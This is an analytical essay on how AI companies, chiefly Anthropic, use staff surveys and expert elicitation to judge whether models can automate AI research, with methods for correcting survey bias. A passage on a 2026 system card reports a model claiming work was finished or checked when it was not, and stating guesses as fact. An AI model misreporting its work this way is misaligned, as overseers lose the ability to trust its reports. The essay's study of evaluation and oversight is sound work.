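The Opus 4 survey could not show that fewer than half of the staff would answer yes. To bring the upper limit on the share who would answer yes down to 1%, Anthropic would need to survey about 300 randomly chosen staff, and none could say yes.

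None of the samples was random, so the real uncertainty is greater. Even 300 answers could not correct a mistake that the whole staff shared.

### How many believers are too many?

Anthropic's test for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 let the company rule out the danger if fewer than half of the respondents thought the model could replace a junior researcher and the median productivity boost was low enough. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that a model could pass this test even if many employees thought it had crossed the threshold. With 18 respondents, eight could say yes and the model would still pass the first part. Greenblatt argued that if even a quarter of employees thought a model could automate the job, that would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could.

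A majority rule makes sense when a mistake in either direction would be equally harmful. Here, a false alarm would lead the company to take some unnecessary precautions, while a missed danger could be catastrophic, so concern from far fewer than half of the staff surveyed ought to be enough to trigger a closer look.

Requiring more than a few yeses has some merit, however. An employee who sees the model automate a narrow, repetitive job may be right about that job even if the model can't replace researchers in general. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped the majority rule and wrote that it would expect a model over the threshold to get many yeses across most or all areas of the company. That deals with the problem of narrow jobs, but it leaves more room for judgement after the answers come in, since "many" could mean five or 12.

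The rule did not affect the results for Opus 4 or Opus 4.5, since nobody said yes in either survey. Greenblatt agreed that Opus 4.5 was very probably below the threshold, but mainly because of other evidence, including METR's tests.

### Are heavy users the best judges?

The best argument for asking employees is that they have used the model on real research. A test lasting a few hours cannot show whether a model will lose track of a project in its second week, but a researcher who works with it every day will probably notice. The employees who tried Opus 4.6 reported weaknesses that would not be obvious from its test scores. They said it had difficulty revising its plans when it got new information and keeping track of large codebases, and they thought it lacked taste in finding simple solutions.

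The same argument is a reason to survey the heaviest users, who have seen the most successes and failures. But people tend to use a tool heavily when it suits their work, so heavy users are a self-selected sample. When Anthropic broadened its sample for Opus 4.6, it worried that heavy users might have jobs that were unusually easy to automate, but also that people without much experience of a model could not form an informed opinion of it.

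If heavy users are more easily impressed, the fact that all 18 people asked about Opus 4.5 said no is stronger evidence than the same result from a random group would have been. If they had said yes, Anthropic would have had to ask whether this was true only of their own work.

A company that wants both knowledgeable respondents and a broad sample could report the two groups' answers separately. The Opus 4.6 sample mixed the groups, and METR recommended that Anthropic describe more clearly what access respondents had to the model and for how long.

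### Pride and reluctance

Employees could overrate or underrate their company's model. People who have spent months building a model may be proud of it and overrate what it can do. In the first weeks after Mythos Preview became available inside Anthropic, staff claimed several times that it had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan rather than discovering something itself. Anthropic acknowledged that it had checked only the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

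An employee may also be reluctant to give an answer that would mean more work for colleagues or delay a release. The title and introduction of the Opus 4.6 questionnaire made those consequences clear. Anonymity might have reduced any such reluctance, but Anthropic was able to contact the five people who had said yes, so it must have known who gave which answer. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, although people may find it harder to defend an alarming answer in a conversation than to give it on a questionnaire.

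The motive to avoid a yes was probably weaker in February 2026 than it looks. Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It did so partly to keep its compliance from depending on such subjective judgements. The security measures the threshold required were also in place. A yes would therefore have triggered few new precautions, though it would have weakened the company's public argument that the risk was very low.

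Nobody has measured which pressure is stronger. The company could test for reluctance by giving half the respondents a neutral questionnaire and the other half one that explains what a yes would trigger. But with only 16 people, the experiment would detect only a very large effect.

### The fourfold productivity claim

Anthropic also asked its technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than having no AI at all. The geometric mean of their answers, which reduces the influence of a few very high ones, was about four times. By then, a model could cross Anthropic's new threshold for automated research either by doubling the pace of AI progress or by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic took the survey figure seriously but did not think that the pace of progress had doubled.

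Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the fourfold figure is hard to interpret because productivity can mean several things. Redwood, an AI safety research group, proposed imagining that employees had no AI but could do everything faster, including thinking, writing and attending meetings, and asking how much faster they would need to be for the company to get as much done as it does now. If the answer were four times, Redwood would expect full automation of AI research much sooner than it currently does. Its own rough guess was 1.55 times.

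Both figures could be honest answers to different questions. Suppose an engineer uses AI to make, in one hour, ten charts that would have taken four hours by hand. The engineer is four times as fast at making charts, but if they needed only two and would never have made the other eight without AI, the time saved is much smaller.

The difference matters a great deal for risk. In Redwood's simplified model, research progress depends on how fast people work, L, and on how much computing power they have for experiments, C:

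research speed = L^0.55 × C^0.45.

If people work four times as fast with the same computing power, research speeds up by 4^0.55, or about 2.15 times. Redwood attributes about two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress becomes

(2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3 = 1.75 times as fast.

Using Redwood's guess of 1.55 instead of 4 gives a result of only about 1.2. The result also depends on the exponent, for which Redwood considered values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Over that range, a true fourfold speed-up would make progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast, so the upper end would exceed Anthropic's threshold of a doubling.

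Anthropic used a different estimate of how much progress depends on researchers' output. It thought productivity gains would have to be about ten times larger than the survey suggested for progress to double. In Redwood's model, a speed-up of about 5.3 times would be enough. The two organisations therefore disagree about what the staff's answers mean and about how much danger the same answer would indicate.

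Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it. Anthropic has published something similar for research with less bearing on safety. Its *Claude at Work Survey* is the questionnaire from a study of how AI is changing its employees' jobs, and it includes questions about their experience, team and when they joined.

### From counting answers to collecting impressions

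The question about replacing an entry-level researcher mattered less once Anthropic had adopted its new threshold, because a company could double its rate of progress without replacing anyone entirely. METR gave the example of AI writing all the code, running all the experiments and analysing the results while people still chose the direction of research.

When assessing Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the most weight to its daily experience of using the model, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. The official responsible for the policy reached this judgement by talking to employees and observing their work. Anthropic admitted that it was difficult to show outsiders the basis for this judgement.

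Anthropic took the same approach in later system cards, which lack the staff survey section found in earlier ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, supports the company's judgement with examples from 886 everyday uses of the model. In 41 of them the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it was not. These failures are evidence that the model was not yet a reliable substitute for a researcher. But the company used its own AI to find them, and without a comparable record of human researchers' mistakes, it is hard to know how far the model was behind them.

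Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, adds a test based on real problems that Anthropic's engineers had solved. The model is given the company's code, logs and messages from before each problem was solved and has to find the cause. Anthropic thinks a model capable of replacing its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. A test score is easier to check than an impression, although Anthropic still chose the problems and the threshold. It also used other measures of research speed that it kept out of the public report.

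METR examined Mythos 5.1 before its release and interviewed a member of the Anthropic team that studies automated AI research. In METR's own tests, the model was impressive at a task with a clear numerical goal but fell short of experts at open-ended research and reasoning. The Anthropic researcher had described the same weaknesses. This agreement between an insider's impressions and outside tests is more persuasive than another dozen answers from the same company would have been, though one interview cannot show what the rest of the staff thought.

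### Other companies

These surveys are evidence only about how Anthropic uses its employees' judgement. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may rely on their own employees in a similar way, because once a model passes the available tests, any developer has to rely on somebody's opinion of what it can do, whether or not it runs a survey and publishes the results. Anthropic's surveys drew criticism partly because the company disclosed enough about them for outsiders to find the flaws.

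An outside body could make the companies easier to compare by asking staff at each one the same questions, as Redwood suggested. Some of the necessary cooperation already exists. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside their companies for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

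## Which corrections work

Some faults in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees were unrelated to where the respondents worked. A finer probability scale and follow-up conversations with people who had said no would have improved the result with the same respondents. This supports the more general view that where experts work matters little if organisers ask clear questions, check the experts' accuracy and combine their answers well.

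### The case for procedure

Better procedure can greatly change an estimate. When Livermore asked its experts better questions and collected new ground-motion estimates, its mean earthquake hazard fell by a factor of 5 to 30. By comparison, giving industry an extra 30% of the seats on a typical panel of toxicologists would change the share accepting the animal evidence by about six percentage points. The comparison is rough because the units differ, but an organiser with a small budget might reasonably spend it on improving the questions rather than on balancing the panel.

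Experts' employers may also affect their estimates less than people expect. LEAP, a three-year panel survey, tracks the forecasts of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences among the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals.

A good procedure also saves the organiser from guessing at experts' motives. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), experts gave their estimates confidentially to an independent facilitator. They also answered questions about past price changes whose answers only the analysts knew, and the estimates of those who did best carried the most weight in the final forecast. Such a system would reduce the influence of a supermarket employee who made poor estimates but keep that of an accurate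 colleague, whereas a ban on industry experts would exclude both.

However, the LEAP experts expected much less AI progress than the leaders of frontier AI companies did, so agreement between broad professions doesn't show that frontier insiders agree with everyone else. The German banks also had a formal procedure, using models that regulators had approved, but they still reported lower risks when their capital requirements depended on the estimates. Good procedure also includes quite different techniques, each of which addresses only some causes of bias.

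### Balancing the sample

The easiest response to selection is to publish who was invited and who replied. This doesn't correct the estimates, but it helps readers judge how selection may have biased them. Uuk and colleagues published these figures, which show that industry's share fell by more than half between the invitations and the replies. The share of experts living in the United States fell from 54% to 41%, and the share in senior jobs fell from 33% to 25%.

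Organisers can also set a quota for each type of employer and recruit until they fill it. A quota controls the mix of employers but not the mix of opinions within each type, because the first company researchers to accept may be the ones most interested in the subject.

Reporting each group's answers separately lets readers combine them as they see fit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 58% of experts, 70% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. It also compares the 2025 and 2026 answers of the same 264 experts and superforecasters, so new panel members cannot explain why both groups came to expect a larger impact from AI.

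Reweighting also adjusts the total. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 about AI able to do most jobs as well as a typical person. The table shows the average probability each group gave to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, meaning an existential catastrophe.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Probability of catastrophe |
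|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| Most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |

If each group counts in proportion to its replies, the average is 17%, close to the published overall figure of 18%. If each group counts in proportion to its invitations, the average is

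(88 × 18% + 111 × 24% + 250 × 6% + 100 × 8%) ÷ 549 = 12%.

The most worried group was also the most likely to reply, which raised the overall estimate by about half. Reweighting the groups corrects for this, but it gives members of a Greek professional association 46% of the influence, a share nobody would choose when designing a panel. Reweighting helps only if the organiser has a sensible target for how much each group should count.

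Weighting also relies heavily on whoever replied. To restore industry to its share of the invitations, Uuk and colleagues would have had to count each industry reply about 2.2 times. Six people would then have represented 52, and if those six were unusual, weighting would have magnified the error.

### Pursuing people who did not reply

Müller and Bostrom suspected that people who thought human-level AI was unlikely or a confused idea would ignore their questionnaire. One such critic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had given a keynote speech at one of the conferences, wrote to them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire."

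They therefore chose 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three of them answered. The two highly cited authors' dates for a 50% chance of human-level AI were about 25 years earlier than their group's median. The philosophy participant's date was nine years earlier than that group's mean but 55 years later than its median.

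These answers did not support the suspicion that non-respondents expected AI later, but Müller and Bostrom recognised that three people were too few to settle the question. The other 25 had now refused twice, and if strong scepticism made people refuse, the three who answered were probably the least sceptical of the 28.

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) sent machine learning researchers a survey invitation that promised confidentiality and did not mention the survey's content, and 21% responded. They then used public records, which required no cooperation, to compare 406 respondents with a random sample of 399 people who had not responded. They found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin.

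Such a comparison is reassuring only if the characteristics are related to people's forecasts. Among the people who answered, citations and seniority did not predict when they expected AI to outperform humans at every task, so a match on those is weak evidence that the non-respondents held similar beliefs. Region is more useful, because respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected this in 30 years and those who had studied in North America in 74. A large imbalance between regions would therefore have distorted the result. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that respondents could still differ in ways they did not measure, and the comparison could not detect a difference in how worried people were about AI, because CVs don't record that.

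With a fixed budget, an organiser may do better to choose 200 people at random and pursue each with calls, payment and a choice of dates than to send 20,000 emails. A much larger share of the smaller sample might reply.

### How much could the missing answers matter?

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to calculate how far non-response could change a result without assuming anything about the people who are missing. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 20 of the 25 participants called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 157 of the 182 people they invited did not take part. If none of the 157 would have agreed, the share among everyone invited is

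20 ÷ 182 = 11%.

If all of them would have agreed, it is

(20 + 157) ÷ 182 = 97%.

If a share r of those invited take part and a share m of participants say yes, the true share among everyone invited lies between mr and mr + (1 − r). This range is as wide as the non-response rate, here 86%. Interviewing ten times as many people at the same response rate would not narrow it.

In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) recommend that pollsters who know nothing about non-respondents and need a single figure use the midpoint of the range. For the interviews this is 54%, with a possible error of 43 points either way. They apply the same reasoning to a national election poll in which about 1.4% of the voters contacted took part. By the usual method, Donald Trump's share of the two-candidate vote was 54.4%, plus or minus 2.5 points. Allowing for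 the largest possible error from non-response, it was 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. They point out that demographic weighting cannot narrow this range unless the pollster knows something about how non-respondents would vote.

Even a rough limit on how non-respondents would answer can narrow the margin considerably. Dominitz and Manski suggest that it may be reasonable to put Trump's support among non-respondents between 30% and 70%, because about two thirds of American voters are partisans and split almost evenly between the parties. This assumption cuts the margin from 49.3 points to 19.7.

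The same approach can make a vague argument about bias specific. Most of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited would agree about automated research if at least 72 of the 157 non-participants (46%) did. Readers will find that easy to believe if they think most non-participants were too busy, but may not if they think those people ignored the invitation because the subject seemed far-fetched. The calculation covers only the people invited, who were not a cross-section of AI researchers.

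### Modelling who takes part

In the 1970s the economist James Heckman proposed a way to estimate the missing answers instead of merely setting limits on them. Suppose a person's level of worry about AI is

y = a + e,

where a is the average for the whole field and e is the person's difference from it. The person takes part in a survey if

b + cz + u > 0,

where z is something that makes participation more likely, such as payment, b and c are constants, and u covers every other reason for taking part. If worried people are keener to reply, e and u are correlated. When both follow bell curves, the average among participants is

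a + kλ,

where k measures how strongly worry and participation go together. The value of λ depends only on the share of people who take part. It is the same ratio, φ(t) ÷ p, that determined how far the beliefs of people who join AI companies might differ from the field's.

Now suppose an organiser offers a random half of the invitees $50 and the other half $500. In the first half 20% reply, so λ is 1.40, and their worry averages 60 out of 100. In the second half 60% reply, λ is 0.64, and their worry averages 50. This gives two equations,

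a + 1.40k = 60 and a + 0.64k = 50,

and the solution is k = 13 and a = 42. The less selective half is less worried, and extending the trend to full participation puts the field's average well below both results.

The calculation works because the payment affects whether people reply but not what they believe. It would have failed if the organiser had instead compared members of an AI safety society with non-members. Members might reply more often and also worry more for reasons unconnected with replying, and the equations could not separate the two. If everyone receives the same offer, there is one equation for two unknowns. A statistician can still get an answer by relying on the exact shape of the bell curve, but nobody can check that shape among people who never replied.

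Even with random payments, researchers can only extrapolate the answers of the most reluctant people. The method also needs hundreds of replies, so it could help a large survey of conference authors but not a panel of 12.

### Getting honest answers

None of these methods helps if people conceal what they think. If 30% of a company's researchers privately believe that its newest model is too dangerous to release, but only half of them admit it in a survey with names attached, the result is 15%.

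Anonymity is the simplest remedy. If two thirds of those who had held back speak up when anonymous, the result rises to 25%. The rest may not trust the promise of anonymity, especially in a small survey. Having an outside body collect the answers would help, because the employer would never hold them.

Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, protects people even if their employer sees every answer. In one version, each researcher privately rolls a die. Anyone who rolls a one says yes, anyone who rolls a six says no, and everyone else answers truthfully. If a share q holds the sensitive opinion, the share saying yes is

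1/6 + (4/6)q.

Suppose 36.7% say yes. Then q = (36.7% − 16.7%) ÷ 66.7% = 30%, which is the correct figure. Nearly a third of the people who said yes do not hold the opinion, so a manager cannot treat a yes as an admission. But with 400 people, the margin of error is about 7 points, compared with 4.5 for honest answers to a direct question. Some people also refuse to say yes when the die requires it, which lowers the estimate.

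In a list experiment, half the researchers see four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I think our newest model is too dangerous to release". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, the difference of 0.3 means that 30% agree with the extra statement. Researchers don't reveal their own opinion unless they report that all five are true.

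List experiments need very large samples. If the number of statements each respondent reports as true has a standard deviation of 1, a sample of 400 people gives a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take roughly 6,100 people, which is more than the number who listed Anthropic as their employer on LinkedIn in July 2026.

Researchers can seldom check how well randomised response and list experiments work, because they rarely know the truth about a sensitive subject. In a 2016 study, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro were able to compare survey estimates with the official result of a 2011 referendum on abortion in Mississippi. Direct questions substantially underestimated the vote against the proposal, while both indirect methods came much closer. The result is encouraging, although admitting a vote to a stranger is different from criticising an employer.

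The psychologist Dražen Prelec took another approach in 2004 with the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards honesty when nobody can verify the answers. Each person gives an opinion and predicts how many others will share it. The score for an opinion is

ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share),

using a geometric average. If 30% say the model is too dangerous and the average prediction was 15%, each of them scores ln 2 = 0.69. If 70% say it is safe enough and the average prediction was 85%, each of those scores −0.19. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

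Prelec's method relies on people who hold an opinion usually thinking it is more common than others do. They should therefore expect it to turn out more common than the group predicts, so giving their true opinion offers them the best chance of a reward, provided that most other people also answer honestly. Prelec's proof also requires a large group whose members start from similar assumptions. In practice, a prize of a few hundred dollars may not outweigh experts' fears for their careers or hopes that their shares will be valuable.

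Questions about other people's opinions are also easy to misreport. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* found an error in its account of one such question, and the institute revised it.

### Weighting experts by their accuracy

The mathematician Roger Cooke's method, the Classical Model, tests experts before relying on their estimates. Each expert answers seed questions, to which the analyst knows the answers and the experts do not. For each question, experts give three figures that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. For a perfectly calibrated expert, about 5% of the true values will fall below the lowest figure, 45% between the lowest and middle figures, 45% between the middle and highest, and 5% above the highest.

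Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. For N questions, the gap between the expert's results and the ideal is

T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ ÷ pₖ),

where sₖ is the share of true values that fell in range k and pₖ is the share that should have. The calibration score C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The information score I is higher for experts who give narrow ranges. An expert's weight is then proportional to

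C × I,

or zero if C is below a cut-off, which the analyst chooses to give the combined panel the best score.

Suppose there are 20 seed questions. For one expert, the true values fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 across the four ranges, exactly as they should, so T = 0 and C = 1. Another expert habitually guesses too low, and the true values fall 0, 4, 10 and 6 across the ranges, from lowest to highest. T is then 17.1 and C is about 0.0007. Even if the second expert's ranges are twice as informative, that expert receives only about 0.1% of the weight. The method would therefore give almost no weight to an insider who consistently underestimated risks of the kind in the seed questions, whatever the reason.

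The evidence that performance weights improve forecasts is fairly good but contested. Cooke and Goossens compared them with equal weights in 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that Cooke and Goossens judged the results on the same questions they had used to set the weights, which favours performance weights. In 2017 Colson and Cooke repeated the comparison for 33 later studies, setting the weights with some of the seed questions and scoring the panels on the rest. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33, compared with 32 when Colson and Cooke used the same questions for both. The advantage came from narrower ranges, and equal weights did better on calibration alone.

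Holding back questions may not make the test fully independent, because the answers to seed questions often share a common cause, such as a worldwide rise in terrorism that affects the figures for every region. If some of those questions set the weights and others test them, an expert who happened to foresee that rise does well on both. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 seed questions in three published studies contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations, such dependence led the usual score to reject as many as 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, instead of the intended 5%.

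Ten questions are certainly too few to rank experts reliably. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), Bolger and Rowe calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. The method can also give very few experts most of the influence. In a study of political violence, all 15 experts whom Calleo rescored had calibration scores below 0.001, and one received 98% of the weight. If that expert had worked for a company with a stake in the answer, the other experts would have done little to offset the conflict of interest.

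### Does a good record carry over to AI catastrophe?

Seed questions should resemble the questions that matter. An analyst can test food-price forecasters on past food prices, but can't test forecasters of AI takeover the same way because no takeover has happened. The obvious substitute is to score people on near-term questions about AI and other threats, then look at the long-term forecasts of those who score best.

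The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the most direct test so far of weighting forecasters by accuracy. The institute's 2022 tournament had 169 participants, a mix of specialists and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions have now resolved. The two groups were almost equally accurate overall, and accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates of long-term risk, including the risk from AI. Giving more weight to the better short-term forecasters would therefore have made little difference to the tournament's estimate of catastrophe.

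Forecasting skill may still matter for judging long-term risk. Many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or trends that continued, and individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. Such questions may not distinguish good judges from lucky ones. More of the questions will resolve in 2030. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls extending track-record weighting to long-term questions an open problem.

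The result also depends on which questions the organiser scores. Across four AI benchmarks in the tournament, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 25%, and superforecasters 10%. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with events over 18 months and concludes that superforecasters predicted much too slow a pace, AI experts did better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics until about 2054, and reports that AI had solved hundreds of important ones by October 2026.

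If organisers scored people only on their predictions of how fast AI will progress, they might therefore give the most weight to those with the largest financial interest in AI. Given this record, company leaders' predictions of speed deserve some respect. But near-term questions about control, such as whether AI agents will break out of a test environment by a given date, would better test how well these leaders judge the danger.

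Organisers might also ask AI systems for forecasts. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that these systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions, but it is still unknown how far this extends to other kinds of question. Using them would not remove the recruitment problem either, because the companies under assessment build many of the strongest models.

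### Showing outsiders the evidence

A panel of insiders and outsiders can correct an information effect only if the outsiders see what the insiders have seen. Discussion alone seems to do little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament that brought specialists and superforecasters together from June to October. The full results showed that months of debate had barely changed either group's views.

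In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. These questions give both sides something to check, but the participants exchanged arguments rather than a company's confidential test results.

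An organiser could find out how much of the gap between insiders' and outsiders' estimates comes from internal evidence by randomly splitting the outsiders into two groups. Suppose insiders put a risk at 20% and outsiders put it at 5%. One group of outsiders only talks to the insiders, and its estimate rises to 8%. The other group also reads the internal evidence, and its estimate rises to 12%. Persuasion then accounts for 3 points of the original 15-point gap and the evidence for 4, while 8 points remain.

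The company should not be the only one choosing the documents, since it could leave out the most alarming or the most reassuring results. Original records can add a lot to a summary. In METR's review of Anthropic's survey, the full questionnaire revealed problems that the published summary had not. Insiders can present the evidence without supplying probabilities themselves, as in the SSHAC procedure.

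### Costs and limits

| Remedy | Effect addressed | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the sampling frame and results by group | Selection | Very little; small groups may be identifiable | Reveals an imbalance but does not correct it |
| Employer quotas and reweighting | Selection between groups | A few replies may carry great weight | Changes Müller and Bostrom's catastrophe figure from 17% to 12% |
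| Pursuing non-respondents | Selection through non-response | Considerable time and money per person | 3 replies from 28 people |
| Worst-case bounds | Selection through non-response | Often a very wide range | Follow from arithmetic alone |
| Heckman's model | Selection through non-response | Random payments and a large sample | Depends on assumptions that are hard to check |
| Anonymity | Reporting | Little, but less scope for follow-up | Depends on trust |
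| Randomised response and list experiments | Reporting | Much larger samples | Came closer than direct questions to a known vote |
| Bayesian truth serum | Reporting | Payments and a second question | Sound in theory; little tested on industry staff |
| Cooke's method | Any bias that also affects the seed questions | Writing good seed questions | Beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies; untested on AI catastrophe |
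| Sharing insiders' evidence | Information | Access and confidentiality agreements | Forecasting Research Institute's tournament tested debate, not confidential evidence |

No method in the table reverses an influence effect. Organisers can only dilute it by adding people who never worked in the industry, or penalise it with Cooke's method if it shows up in answers to the seed questions, which it may not when the danger is unprecedented.

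Selection into the field itself is almost as hard to correct. Some students avoid a subject because they find it frightening or absurd, and nobody keeps a list of them. Quotas and weights can only balance the experts who exist, so they cannot recover these students' opinions.

The methods also cannot reveal a mistake that all the experts share, such as the belief in 2006 that house prices would hold up. Performance weights would have made that mistake worse if the seed questions had come from the boom years, because the most confident optimists would have had the best records.
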